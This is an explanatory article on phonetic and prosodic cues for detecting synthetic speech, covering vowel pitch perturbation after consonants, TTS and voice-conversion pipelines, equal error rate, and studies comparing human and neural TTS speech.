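# Phonetic and prosodic cues for detecting synthetic speech

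## Speech sounds, pitch and how machines generate them

Synthetic speech is computer-generated speech. Text-to-speech (TTS) systems produce it from writing, while voice conversion systems make a recording of one person sound like another. Both are used in products such as virtual assistants and film dubbing, but they also help impostors. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026) describe two cases in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*. In 2019, a British energy company lost $243,000 to a caller who used AI to imitate the voice of its parent company's chief executive. During the 2024 US primaries, voters received robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice.

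Research on detection looks for properties that separate synthetic speech from bona fide speech, meaning recordings of a person speaking. Most current detectors are neural networks that learn their own cues. A smaller line of work starts from phonetics, the study of speech sounds, and looks for small regularities that the human body leaves in the voice and that a generator may not reproduce. But human and generated recordings can differ on average in such a regularity and still overlap too much for it to help judge a single clip. A cue that works on single clips today may also disappear with the next generator.

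### The voice as source and filter

In speech, air from the lungs passes between the vocal folds, two elastic bands of tissue in the larynx, and makes them vibrate. The number of vibrations per second is the fundamental frequency, or f0, measured in hertz (Hz). Listeners hear f0 as pitch. A typical man's f0 is around 80 to 120 Hz, and women's voices are usually higher. *Prosody* (Gibbon, 2017) distinguishes between the vibration rate of the larynx, the f0 of the sound wave and the pitch that a listener perceives, but the difference rarely matters here.

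Speakers raise f0 mainly by contracting the cricothyroid muscle, which stretches and tenses the vocal folds. Other muscles bring the folds together to start the vibration and pull them apart to stop it. Because the two sets of muscles are fairly independent, the tension of the folds can keep changing while they are not vibrating. The vibration is never perfectly regular. Jitter measures how much successive cycles vary in length, shimmer measures how much they vary in strength, and the harmonics-to-noise ratio (HNR) measures how periodic the voice is overall.

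On its own, the vibration would be a buzz made up of f0 and its whole-number multiples, the harmonics. The throat, mouth and nose have resonances, called formants, that strengthen some harmonics and weaken others. The lowest three formants (F1, F2 and F3) largely determine which vowel a listener hears. In a man's "ee", F1 is near 240 Hz and F2 near 2,400 Hz; in "ah", they are near 750 and 940 Hz. Moving the tongue, jaw and lips shifts the formants, so a singer can change the vowel and the note independently.

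This description of speech as a sound source followed by a filter is called the source-filter model. *Voice Acoustics*, an introduction from the University of New South Wales, treats it as a common simplification. It is a simplification partly because the tongue, jaw and larynx are mechanically connected, and some of the most important cues for detection arise where these parts pull on each other.

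A single vowel or consonant is a segment. Among consonants, obstruents block or narrow the flow of air (p, b, s, z), and sonorants let it pass freely (m, n, l). English obstruents mostly come in pairs that differ in voicing. The mouth does much the same thing for "s" and "z", but the vocal folds normally vibrate only during "z". Stops such as "p" and "d" close the mouth completely for a moment, while fricatives such as "s" and "v" leave a narrow gap.

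### Large-scale and fine-grained prosody

Prosody is the pitch, timing, loudness and rhythm of speech. The part people notice spans words and sentences. Intonation is the melody of a phrase or a whole utterance, and phrasing groups words by pauses and by lengthening the last syllable before a break. Speakers use both to convey meaning. In one of Gibbon's examples, a strong accent on the first word of "Willy married Mary" corrects someone who thought Jack had married her.

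This melody also contains much smaller pitch movements that speakers don't intend. In *Modelling microprosodic effects can lead to an audible improvement in articulatory synthesis*, Krug, Gerazov and colleagues (2021) distinguish intentional macroprosody from microprosody, which consists of f0 movements of about one to two semitones that last roughly 30 to 150 milliseconds (ms). A semitone is the step between neighbouring piano keys, a frequency change of about 6%, or 6 Hz at 100 Hz. Each movement belongs to a particular segment and is added to the intonation at that moment.

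That makes the consonant's effect hard to measure. An f0 of 130 Hz at the start of a vowel could reflect the consonant before it, the accent on the word, or the speaker's mood. Kirby and Ladd (2016), in *Effects of obstruent voicing on vowel F0*, therefore define the consonant's effect as a deflection from the course f0 would otherwise have taken, and estimate that course from the same kind of syllable with an "m" in place of the obstruent. An "m" makes a good baseline because the vocal folds can keep vibrating through it without adjustment, and air escapes through the nose so easily that the pressure driving the vibration hardly changes.

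### How a consonant moves the pitch of the next vowel

Consonant-induced f0 perturbation is the small, short change in a vowel's pitch caused by the consonant before it. The most consistent finding across decades of work and many languages is that f0 starts higher after voiceless obstruents than after voiced ones. The "ay" in "say" begins higher than the "ay" in "nay".

The usual explanation is that speakers tense the vocal folds to keep them from vibrating during a "p" or an "s", and some of the tension remains when the vowel starts, so the folds vibrate faster. Kirby and Ladd cite recordings of muscle activity that support this. In both Dutch and American English, cricothyroid activity peaks in the middle of a voiceless stop, when there is no pitch to control, which suggests that its purpose is to stop the voice. For voiced obstruents, the speaker has to keep the folds vibrating, but air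 trapped behind closed lips soon stops the vibration. Lowering the larynx enlarges the cavity and keeps the air moving, and it also tends to lower f0.

Whether this lowering reaches the vowel is less clear. In 16 speakers of French and Italian, languages whose "b" has strong voicing throughout, Kirby and Ladd found that f0 dropped while the mouth was closed, but that after the release it was indistinguishable from f0 after "m". Xu and Xu (2021), in *Consonantal F0 perturbation in American English involves multiple mechanisms*, did find lowering in the vowel. They recorded eight Americans reading words such as "say", "day" and "nay" in a fixed sentence, marked every single cycle of the vocal folds, corrected the marks by hand, and aligned whole syllables instead of vowels. Three effects came out:

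- a large, brief jump in f0 as the voice starts, fading after about 40 ms;
- a smaller rise of around 8 Hz after voiceless consonants, which shrinks gradually over the rest of the syllable;
- a fall of around 6 Hz after some voiced consonants.

In statements, the jump averaged 46 Hz after voiceless fricatives like "s", 13 Hz after voiceless stops and 18 Hz after voiced stops, so it does not follow the textbook division between voiced and voiceless consonants. Xu and Xu suspect that only the light outer layer of the vocal folds vibrates for the first few cycles, as in falsetto, and they keep the stiffening account for the longer rise. They call the findings provisional because the study had eight speakers and its alignment method rests on an assumption about how people time their pitch movements.

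Pitch-tracking software commonly smooths its output. In a side result, Xu and Xu found that when they trimmed and smoothed their f0 curves in the conventional way, f0 at the start of the vowel differed clearly between voiced and voiceless stops (p = 0.003). The difference disappeared when they used the raw cycles from the same recordings (p = 0.93). The results of fine-grained pitch studies, including comparisons of human and synthetic speech, therefore depend partly on the pitch tracker.

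Speakers take more than 100 ms on average to change pitch deliberately by one semitone, so the 40 ms jump is unlikely to be deliberate. The longer effects leave more room for habit. Ting, Clayards and colleagues (2025), in *The Crosslinguistic Distribution of Vowel and Consonant Intrinsic F0 Effects*, examined recordings of read speech in twenty languages and found the consonant effect in all of them. Its direction was always the same, but its size varied greatly, in ways they could only partly explain. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Ability of Neural TTS Systems to Model Consonant-Induced F0 Perturbation*, also allow that speakers may strengthen the effect to keep similar sounds distinct. It seems that the body determines the effect's direction, while its size depends partly on the language and the speaker.

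### Why high vowels have higher pitch

Vowels pronounced with the tongue high in the mouth, such as "ee" and "oo", also tend to have a higher f0 than low vowels such as "ah". Arnold et al. (2023) cite an average difference of 1.65 semitones across languages, which is about 12 Hz for a voice at 120 Hz.

Chen, Whalen and Tiede (2021), in *A dual mechanism for intrinsic f0*, analysed nearly 44,000 vowels from 44 American speakers wearing small markers on the tongue and jaw. Average f0 was higher for high vowels in 42 of the speakers, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The favoured explanation has long been tongue-pull, in which the muscle that bunches the tongue upward and forward also drags the hyoid bone forward, tilting the cartilage of the larynx and stretching the vocal folds. But tongue-pull cannot explain why low vowels differ from one another, since they make little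 use of that muscle. Chen and colleagues separated the effects of the tongue and jaw statistically and found that jaw height contributed more than tongue height. They conclude that there is also a jaw-push, in which a lowered jaw presses the same structures backward and slackens the vocal folds.

A rival account is that speakers deliberately raise the pitch of high vowels to make them easier to tell apart. Surprising support comes from people who speak with the oesophagus because their larynx has been surgically removed. They also raise the pitch of high vowels, although their tongue is no longer connected to vocal folds. Proponents of the mechanical account reply that these speakers reproduce, out of habit, a pattern that was once automatic. If so, even a human voice can show the pattern without the mechanism, which is roughly what a speech generator would have to do.

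### From text to waveform

A modern TTS system usually works in three stages.

1. A linguistic front end converts the spelling into a sequence of phonemes, the abstract sound units of the language, so that "said" and "bed" end in the same two units.
2. An acoustic model turns the phonemes into a compact description of the sound. Commonly this is a mel spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency bands along the other, in which each cell holds the energy of one band in one short frame.
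3. A vocoder turns the description into an audible waveform.

Speech synthesis systems differ in how they produce pitch. Tacotron 2, from 2018, has no separate variable for it. The model generates the spectrogram frame by frame, each frame depending on the ones before, and f0 is only implicit in the pattern of harmonics. FastSpeech 2, from 2020, generates all frames in parallel, which is faster but means that a frame can't depend on earlier ones. To compensate, dedicated components predict the duration, energy and f0 of the speech before the system generates the spectrogram. Tacotron 2 would therefore have to learn a rise in pitch after "s" as part of learning to generate spectrograms, while in FastSpeech 2 the pitch predictor would have to supply it.

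Predicting pitch explicitly does not ensure fine detail. Krug and colleagues note that intonation models for parametric synthesis, an older family of methods that also models pitch separately, usually leave out microprosody. Statistical parametric methods also tended to average out variation until the voice sounded flat.

Several newer designs combine or change these stages. VITS (2021) merges the acoustic model and the vocoder into one network. VALL-E (2023) replaces the spectrogram with discrete codes from an audio compressor and predicts them in sequence, much as a language model predicts words, so pitch is again implicit. NaturalSpeech 3 (2024) keeps separate codes for content, timbre and prosody. Diffusion models start from noise and remove it step by step, guided by the text. In voice cloning, another network converts a short sample of a person's speech into a list of numbers, called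 a speaker embedding, which steers the acoustic model toward that voice. The clone may sound like the target, but the model still predicts the pitch of every syllable, because the target never spoke the sentence.

### Where voice conversion gets its pitch

Voice conversion takes a real utterance by one speaker and makes it sound like another. In the pipeline that Sun and colleagues describe, a content encoder extracts what is said while retaining as little as possible of the speaker's identity, and a separate f0 extractor measures the pitch. A conversion model combines both with an embedding of the target speaker to produce new acoustic features, which a vocoder turns into audio.

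Here the pitch can be a copy. Since the target may have a higher or livelier voice, the system has to rescale it, and a traditional way of doing so matches the mean and the spread:

f0(new) = target mean + (target spread ÷ source spread) × (f0(old) − source mean)

Suppose the source speaker's f0 averages 110 Hz with a standard deviation of 20 Hz, and the target's averages 200 Hz with a standard deviation of 30 Hz. A vowel that starts at 120 Hz after an "s", 10 Hz above the source's mean, comes out at 215 Hz, 15 Hz above the target's. The small rise survives because a human larynx produced it. An extractor that smooths heavily would reduce the rise, and some systems pass on no pitch track at all. AutoVC, from 2019, passes the source speech through a narrow bottleneck, and its output often has flattened prosody. Still, there is no obvious reason why a cue that exposes TTS would also expose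 a conversion system that copies f0 from a person.

### Equal error rate

Researchers can use the equal error rate (EER) to compare how well different cues separate real speech from fake. A detector typically gives each recording a score and counts it as real if the score is above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold lets fewer fakes through but rejects more genuine recordings. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where these two mistakes occur at the same rate.

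Say that five real recordings score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and five fakes score 0.65, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Threshold | Real recordings rejected | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 0.55 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.68 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

The two error rates are equal at a threshold of 0.55, giving an EER of 20%. Each rate is a share of its own group, either real or fake recordings, so the EER stays the same whether fakes make up half of the recordings or one in a thousand.

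Chance level is an equal error rate of 50%. If the scores are unrelated to whether a recording is real, any threshold accepts the same share, q, of fakes and of real recordings. The detector then wrongly accepts q of the fakes and wrongly rejects 1 − q of the real recordings, and these two error rates are equal only when q is one half.

An EER well above 50% means that the scores do separate real speech from fake, but the fakes tend to get the higher scores. If the two groups in the example are swapped in this way, then at a threshold of 0.55 the detector rejects four of five real recordings and accepts four of five fakes, an EER of 80%. Reversing the scores would bring it back to 20%. This tends to happen when a property that marked fakes in the dataset the detector learned from marks real speech in another dataset. A user without labelled examples cannot know that the scores need reversing.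 A result of 52% on a small test is probably due to chance.

The EER also shows how well a difference in averages separates two groups. If a measurement follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, the best threshold lies midway between the two averages, and the EER depends only on the gap between them in standard deviations. A gap of half a standard deviation, which a large study would easily detect, gives an EER of about 40%. A gap of two standard deviations gives 16%, and an EER of 5% requires a gap of about 3.3.

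### Two expectations about bodily cues

Sun and colleagues expect phonetic detail to become more important for detection. They argue that vocoders leave fewer and fewer flaws in the spectrum, so the next generation of detectors will have to rely on the biology and linguistics of voice production. On this view, cues rooted in the body will last because they are hard to imitate. A generator has no larynx to stiffen and no jaw to pull on it, and it is not explicitly trained to raise pitch after an "s". Because training rewards a small average error, its output drifts toward an average speaker and loses the details a particular anatomy would add.

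The opposing view is that a better-trained generator will learn these cues, because they are statistical patterns like any others. Every human recording in the training data contains them, in a consistent direction, and the datasets have grown. BASE TTS, a 2024 system, was trained on more than 100,000 hours of speech. The pattern is also simple enough that Krug and colleagues used a short formula to add it to a synthesiser that simulates the vocal tract. In their formula, f0 starts 11.1 Hz higher than it otherwise would after each voiceless obstruent, and the excess decays exponentially, falling to about a third after 10 ms. Around each voiced obstruent, f0 dips by up to 10.75 Hz and recovers. A forger could do the same with a few lines of code. However, the formula reproduces the average effect, and Krug and colleagues point out that the size of the effect varies a lot in natural speech.

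A model that averages can still learn f0 perturbation, the effect of a consonant on the pitch of the following vowel. If it learns the average pitch of a vowel after "s" and after "n", it has learned the perturbation, which is the difference between those averages. Averaging does remove variation that can't be predicted from the text, such as jitter, the irregularity of individual vocal-fold cycles. Jitter might therefore stay hard to generate after f0 perturbation has become easy.

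In a listening test by Krug and colleagues, 30 people barely noticed the added pitch movements, though the movements made the speech sound more natural in some cases. Developers who tune their systems by ear therefore have little reason to add the effect if it is missing. But a network that learns to match recordings is trained to reduce any mismatch in the signal, whether or not people can hear it.

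A speech generator could learn the general rule that vowels start at a higher pitch after voiceless obstruents, and apply it to any word. Or it could learn only how common words sound, including this pitch perturbation, and have no basis for producing it in rare words. Yang and colleagues compare frequent and infrequent words to distinguish these possibilities. If generators only memorise, more training data will narrow the gap between synthetic and natural speech word by word, but leave it open for names and unusual vocabulary. If they learn the rule, the gap should close for all words at once, and a detector built on this cue would stop working even if no forger had tried to defeat it.

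## Vowel pitch after different consonants in human and synthetic speech

In March 2026, Yang and colleagues published what they describe as the first systematic test of whether neural TTS systems reproduce consonant-induced f0 perturbation. Their main experiment compared one woman's recordings with synthetic speech in her voice from Tacotron 2 and FastSpeech 2. Both systems matched her pitch pattern in frequent words but lost some or all of it in rare ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that the systems had memorised how particular words sound instead of learning a general rule about consonants. The loss in rare words looks real, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations.

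### One voice, two systems

The voice comes from LJ Speech, a public collection of 13,100 short clips, about 24 hours in all, of a single speaker reading from books. Yang and colleagues used versions of Tacotron 2 and FastSpeech 2 trained only on this corpus, so they could check which words the training data contained. They used the two systems to synthesise 4,210 sentences drawn at random from a billion-word corpus of American speech, fiction, journalism and academic prose. The human vowels came from the LJ Speech recordings, so the human and synthetic voices read different texts.

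An automatic aligner matched each recording to its transcript and marked the start and end of every phoneme. Yang and colleagues then measured f0 at 21 evenly spaced points in each vowel. They dropped vowels in which pitch tracking failed for more than half the duration (10.2%) and vowels shorter than 50 ms (5.3%).

The points are spaced by relative time, so vowels of different lengths can be averaged into one curve. This blurs the curve somewhat, because a 40 ms pitch jump fills two-thirds of a 60 ms vowel but only a fifth of a 200 ms vowel.

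The researchers sorted the vowels by whether they followed a voiceless obstruent, a voiced obstruent or a sonorant, with sonorants as the baseline. They also ranked 14,387 words by frequency in American English and split the list in half. They randomly picked 1,000 vowels for each combination of consonant group, voice and half of the list, for a total of 18,000.

### Estimating the pitch curves

The groups contain different words and vowels, so simply comparing the average of the 1,000 pitch curves in each group could be misleading. If the voiceless group had many words like "see" and the sonorant group many like "mat", the naturally higher pitch of "ee" would look like an effect of the "s".

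Yang and colleagues therefore fitted a generalised additive mixed model, which treats each measured pitch value as a sum:

f0 at a given point = curve for the consonant group + adjustment for the word + adjustment for vowel height + error

The researchers were interested in the curve for the consonant group. The curve is flexible, but constrained so that it doesn't follow random fluctuations in the data. The adjustment for vowel height accounts for the pitch difference between vowels like those in "see" and "mat". The adjustment for the word is needed because speakers often emphasise "no" and rarely emphasise "the", which shifts the pitch for reasons unrelated to "n" or "th".

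The model can't completely separate a word's effect from its consonant's, since "no" always begins with "n". It assumes that word adjustments scatter around zero, and pulls them toward zero for words with few examples. It attributes whatever many words in a consonant group have in common to the group.

The adjustment for individual words gave each frequent word its own curve but each rare word only a constant shift up or down, because most rare words occurred just once or twice. This makes the frequent and rare halves of the list slightly harder to compare. It doesn't explain differences between the human and synthetic voices within either half, since both were analyzed with the same model.

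Neighbouring points in a vowel have nearly the same pitch, so 21 measurements carry much less information than 21 independent ones. The model accounts for this, because otherwise its confidence intervals would be too narrow. The researchers then subtracted one group's curve from another's and marked the stretches where the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

### Frequent and rare words

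In frequent words, f0 followed a similar pattern in all three voices. After voiceless obstruents, it started with a sharp peak and ranged from about 240 to 270 Hz. After voiced obstruents and sonorants, it was fairly steady at about 190 to 220 Hz.

In rare words, the human speaker kept this pattern. FastSpeech 2 lost it, and its pitch curves showed no systematic difference in height or shape between the three consonant groups. Tacotron 2 still produced a higher pitch after voiceless obstruents, but its curves after voiced obstruents and sonorants had the wrong shape or the wrong range.

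A small sample is unlikely to explain FastSpeech 2's result. *FastSpeech 2* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the system, reports that pitch in the LJ Speech recordings has a standard deviation of about 54 Hz. With 1,000 vowels in each group, the difference between the two averages would have a margin of error of about 5 Hz. The true margin is somewhat larger because vowels from the same sentence are not independent, but a gap anywhere near the human one would still have been obvious.

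### Words inside and outside the training data

Word frequency was only a rough proxy for whether a word had occurred in the training data. Yang and colleagues found 70.69% of their frequent words in the LJ Speech transcripts used for training, but also 31.74% of their rare ones.

They then sorted the synthetic vowels directly by whether the word occurred in the training data. For words that did, both systems produced a clear and lasting difference in pitch between vowels after voiceless obstruents and vowels after other consonants, but for words that did not, they produced little or none.

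This is the best evidence for memorisation, but the two analyses aren't fully consistent. If a system reproduced a 50 Hz gap in every word from its training data and no gap in any other word, the rare half of the list should have an average gap of about 16 Hz, because about a third of those words were in the training data. Tacotron 2's partial success roughly matches this prediction, but FastSpeech 2 failed completely, which suggests that one or two occurrences of a word were too few for it to learn the pitch. Yang and colleagues refer to repeated exposure, so their account can accommodate this.

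The direct comparison also can't be made for the human speaker, because every word in the human recordings is in LJ Speech. Nobody knows what pitch gap the speaker would have produced in the words that the systems had no examples of.

### The memorisation account

According to Yang and colleagues, speech synthesis systems store the consonant's effect on vowel pitch word by word, while humans apply it to any word. Someone reading the invented word "blicket" aloud for the first time still tenses the vocal folds for the "k", so the following vowel starts at a higher pitch.

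One difficulty with this account is that Ren and colleagues feed FastSpeech 2 phonemes instead of words, so the network receives the same symbols for the beginning of "sapling" as for the beginning of "sad". Twenty-four hours of speech contseems thousands of examples of "s" before a vowel, and all of them adjust the same parameters. The network could still memorise words, because it combines information from across the sentence and can respond to a whole sequence of phonemes, but it would have to do this even though a simpler and more useful pattern was available.

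Yang and colleagues anticipate this objection. They agree that some trace of the effect should exist even in rare words, but argue that it is too weak or unstable to show up in averages. They suggest that the most important problem with an unfamiliar word is which syllable to stress, because stress largely determines the word's melody. A system might use a safe overall melody and suppress the small consonant effects.

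This explanation does not fit FastSpeech 2 well. Its inventory has 76 symbols, including punctuation, which is nearly twice the number of English phonemes. This is probably because stressed and unstressed vowels have separate symbols. If so, the conversion to phonemes assigns stress, correctly or not, before the network predicts pitch.

Ren and colleagues do provide some support for memorisation. Text alone does not determine how a sentence will be spoken, and they note that a parallel system trained only on text tends to overfit: it learns incidental details of its training recordings and generalises badly. They added pitch, energy and duration to FastSpeech 2 partly to reduce this problem. However, the pitch predictor still has to predict pitch from the text alone.

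A system might memorise syllables instead of words. A rare word should then have a normal pitch gap only if its syllables are common. Synthesising invented words would test this directly, but Yang and colleagues use invented words only as an illustration. The distinction matters for detection because English has far fewer syllables than words, and a modest amount of training data would cover most syllables.

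### Stress and sentence choice

Rare words are usually longer than frequent ones, so more of their vowels are unstressed and inside the word. "Take" has one vowel, while "capitulated" has five, most of them unstressed. The statistical model did not adjust separately for stress or for position in the sentence.

In two studies of German, the f0 gap between vowels after voiceless and voiced stops was smaller or absent in less prominent syllables. Kirby, Kleber and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of prosodic prominence on obstruent-intrinsic F0 and VOT in German*, recorded 22 speakers saying words in fixed sentences. In stressed syllables of emphasised words, f0 was 20 Hz higher after voiceless stops than after voiced ones. In weak syllables of words without emphasis, the gap was 9 Hz and not statistically significant. Pöhnlein and Kleber (2023), in *The emergence of obstruent-intrinsic f0 and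 VOT as cues*, kept every test word emphasised and compared positions within the word. Their 20 speakers of Standard German had a clear gap at the start of the word, before a stressed vowel, and none inside the word, before an unstressed vowel.

If English works similarly, a set of rare words could have a small gap even when a human reads it. The LJ Speech speaker still had the gap in rare words, so rarity alone does not remove the effect. But her rare words came from the books she read, while the synthetic ones came from a corpus of novels, newspapers, academic writing and conversation. If the synthetic set had more unstressed vowels, or if the systems stressed unfamiliar words less strongly, stress would explain part of the difference.

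Comparing identical sentences would remove most of this doubt. When Ren and colleagues trained FastSpeech 2, they set aside 523 LJ Speech clips, roughly an hour of speech, for testing. Researchers could have a system read those sentences and compare each vowel with the same vowel in the human recording. Some of the words would not appear in the rest of the corpus, so the clips would also supply the missing human values for unseen words. An hour of speech might contain too few of these words for a precise result, and then the original speaker or another one would have to record more.

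### An unusually large gap

The pitch gap in the human recordings is also suspiciously large. The middles of the two ranges, 205 and 255 Hz, are 50 Hz apart, or nearly four semitones. If the ranges cover the whole vowel, the gap never falls below about 20 Hz.

In Xu and Xu's laboratory recordings, f0 at the start of the vowel averaged 32 Hz above the nasal baseline after voiceless consonants and 9 Hz above it after voiced ones, a gap of 23 Hz. About 40 ms later, the values had fallen to 10 and 0 Hz. Their eight speakers, four of them men, had lower voices on average than the LJ Speech speaker. Scaled to her voice, the gap would be around 30 Hz at the start and 12 Hz after 40 ms.

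A gap of 50 Hz would be large even in languages where pitch has a bigger role. In a comment on Language Log's *Consonant effects on F0 of following vowels* (2014), the phonetician Andries Coetzee reports a gap of about 40 Hz in Afrikaans. Younger Afrikaans speakers have mostly stopped voicing "d", and pitch now helps to distinguish *dak* (roof) from *tak* (branch). *Transphonologization of onset voicing* also reports a gap of about 40 Hz, between vowels after aspirated and voiced stops in Eastern Kmhmu', a language of Southeast Asia. That gap was measured a tenth of the way into the vowel, and it shrinks to 18 Hz by the middle.

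The measurement method may explain some of the excess. Yang and colleagues aligned their pitch curves at the start of the vowel, and Xu and Xu show that this can make a consonant's effect look larger than it does when whole syllables are aligned. The automatic pitch tracker may also have made errors near voiceless consonants, where the vocal folds are only beginning to vibrate. Yang and colleagues adapted the tracker to each speaker's pitch range in their second experiment, but chose not to in this one so that human and synthetic speech would be treated alike.

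The choice of words may also have contributed. Among frequent English words, those that begin with a voiced "th" are nearly all function words, such as "the", "that" and "they", which speakers seldom emphasise. Their low pitch would lower the average for the voiced group, and the statistical model would attribute much of that effect to the consonants. The voiceless group has function words too ("to", "for", "his"), so the net effect is uncertain. But ordinary read speech need not produce such a large difference. The *Language Log* post measured over 6,000 sentences by 630 speakers, also without controlling for stress, and found that pitch fell by about 10% in the first 50 ms after "p", "t" and "k" and by about 3% after "b", "d" and "g". For a voice at 250 Hz, those are falls of about 25 and 8 Hz. Measuring only the fall in pitch would miss a difference that lasted throughout the vowel, so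 these figures are not directly comparable with the LJ Speech ranges.

If the 50 Hz gap is partly a consonant effect and partly a difference in emphasis between words, the systems' success in frequent words is weaker evidence that they reproduce the consonant effect. They may have learned that "the" has low pitch and "take" has high pitch. Their failure in rare words would then be only partly a failure to reproduce the consonant effect, and partly a failure to place emphasis, which is part of large-scale prosody.

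### Why frame-by-frame and parallel generation might differ

Tacotron 2 is autoregressive, meaning that it uses earlier frames to generate each new one. The consonant therefore only has to influence the pitch at the start of the vowel. A high starting pitch can carry over into the next frames and then fall, as it does in the recordings.

FastSpeech 2 relies on its pitch predictor to raise the pitch after consonants such as "s". During training, the rest of the system receives the true pitch, measured from the recording, so it doesn't have to learn that pitch should be high after an "s". During synthesis, it receives the predictor's estimate instead. If that estimate lacks the rise, no later stage has learned to restore it.

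Preparing the training data also obscures short pitch jumps. Voiceless consonants have no f0, so Ren and colleagues fill the gap with a straight line from the last pitch value before the consonant to the first one after it. This turns a sudden jump at the start of the vowel into the end of a gradual slope. The effect may be harder to learn as a result, but it can still be learned, since FastSpeech 2 reproduced it in frequent words.

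Yang and colleagues suggest that the duration and pitch predictors may smooth over local detail. Overall, FastSpeech 2's pitch varies about as much as human pitch. Ren and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 54.1 for FastSpeech 2, 54.4 for the human recordings and 44.1 for Tacotron 2. But most of that variation comes from intonation, and a system can have varied intonation without the small pitch movements that consonants add. FastSpeech 2 apparently lacks these movements in rare words.

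Listeners do not seem to penalise FastSpeech 2 for reproducing consonant effects less well than Tacotron 2. In a test by Ren and colleagues, 20 English speakers gave FastSpeech 2 an average of 3.83 out of 5, Tacotron 2 an average of 3.70, and human recordings 4.30. The two systems differ in many other ways, so consonant effects could still make a small difference to ratings. Yang and colleagues think that their absence may be one reason why people still rate synthetic speech below recordings.

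The experiment offers only weak evidence that the method of generation matters. It compares one system of each type, and the systems also differ in how they handle pitch and duration. The contrast between them appears only in the analysis by word frequency. In words absent from the training data, Tacotron 2 did about as badly as FastSpeech 2.

### From 2020 to current systems

Both systems are old by the standards of 2026. *Beyond Naturalness*, an August 2026 study of automatic speech evaluation, generated its test speech with commercial systems from Cartesia and ElevenLabs. Yang and colleagues chose the older systems because their training data and design are public, which the experiment required, but this choice limits how far the results apply to speech in circulation now. They also tested deepfakes of public figures, where the difference between frequent and rare words was less pronounced.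 Other traces may persist in newer systems, including in the noise of the consonants themselves, as *An evaluation study of consonants in synthetic speech* (Bhyravajjula, Pandey and Tang, 2026) found for fricatives.

Yang and colleagues expect that much larger and more varied training data could close the gap, as could a component that explicitly models the effect of consonants on pitch. Current systems have already been trained on such data. BASE TTS, for instance, had about 4,000 times as much as the two systems in this experiment.

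If memorisation is the right explanation, the words that still lack the pitch effect would give information about a system's training data. Yang and colleagues propose using these words to estimate the size of the vocabulary a closed commercial system was trained on. This would require many recordings from the same system, because the effect appears only as an average over many vowels.

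## Other speech sounds compared across newer generators

Besides the pitch of a vowel after an "s", a speech generator can get measurable properties of the consonants and vowels themselves wrong, such as the distribution of energy across frequencies in the hiss of the "s". *Production characteristics of obstruents in WaveNET and older TTS systems* (Pandey, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2022) compared such properties in a human voice, in voices from the early neural vocoder WaveNet, and in older synthesisers. Later studies cover many more generators, including recent voice-cloning systems. All of them found average differences from human speech, but their rankings of the sounds conflict, and some of the rankings probably reflect the method of measurement more than the generators.

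### Voiceless consonants in eight systems

Bhyravajjula, Tang and Pandey (2026), in *Spectral Boundary Failures in Voiceless Obstruents Across Modern Neural TTS Architectures*, compared obstruents from eight TTS systems with those in recordings of the same sentences by the woman who recorded LJ Speech. The eight include Tacotron 2, FastSpeech 2, VITS and four systems that generate the spectrogram by diffusion or with a flow, a network that turns random noise into speech features through reversible steps. All eight were trained on LJ Speech, but their training data did not include the test sentences.

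They took seven measurements of each consonant: its duration, average strength, peak strength, the range between its strongest and weakest components, the frequency with the most energy, and the tilt and shape of its spectrum. Tilt is the slope of a straight line through the spectrum. Shape is the standard deviation of the levels at different frequencies, so a flat, noise-like spectrum has a low value. They also added coefficients that roughly imitate how the ear analyses sound. One is high when the energy lies in narrow peaks, as in a vowel, and low when it covers a broad range, as in an "s".

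They expressed each difference as Cliff's delta, the probability that a randomly chosen synthetic sound has a higher value than a randomly chosen human one, minus the probability that it has a lower value. For example, if three human "s" sounds last 90, 100 and 110 ms and three synthetic ones last 95, 105 and 120 ms, the synthetic sound is longer in six of the nine possible pairs and shorter in three, so delta is (6 − 3) ÷ 9, or 0.33. Delta is 0 when neither group tends to have higher values, and +1 or −1 when the groups don't overlap.

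Synthetic voiced stops and fricatives hardly differed from human ones. In voiceless fricatives, the spectra of all eight systems were less flat than in human speech. Delta for spectral shape ranged from 0.27 to 0.57 after a vowel and from 0.23 to 0.28 before one. In voiceless stops before a vowel, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.26. The ear-based measure of narrow peaks gave larger effects, up to 0.63 in fricatives and 0.40 in stops.

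The synthetic "s" is therefore slightly too vowel-like. The effect on fricatives was larger after a vowel than before one, so Bhyravajjula and colleagues suspect that some of the vowel's energy carries over into the consonant. They also suggest that the networks tend to produce vowel-like spectra because most of the training speech is voiced.

None of these differences would be enough to reliably classify a single sound as real or synthetic. If the measurements in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a delta of 0.57 corresponds to an equal error rate of about 29%, and a delta of 0.11 to about 46%.

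### Recent voice-cloning systems

In their broader evaluation of consonants, Bhyravajjula and colleagues also used VCTK, a corpus with many English speakers. Five of the older systems imitated 30 of these speakers. Three recent voice-cloning systems, CosyVoice 2, FishSpeech and Qwen3-TTS, imitated ten of them, each from a single recording. Every synthetic sentence had a matching recording of the real speaker saying the same words.

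With more voices, the contrast between voiced and voiceless sounds mostly disappeared. The mean absolute delta across all measurements was 0.23 in voiced fricatives and 0.21 in voiceless ones. The near-absence of effects in voiced sounds may therefore be specific to LJ Speech.

The researchers also trained classifiers to separate human from synthetic sounds. Each classifier combined several measurements of one class of sound, for one speaker and one system. They trained each one on three-quarters of the utterances and tested it on the rest. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen synthetic sound scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table covers the ten speakers shared by the older and newer systems.

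| Sound class | Average size of delta, older systems | Average size of delta, cloning systems | AUC, older systems | AUC, cloning systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fricatives | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Nasals (m, n, ng) | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Approximants (l, r, w, y) | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

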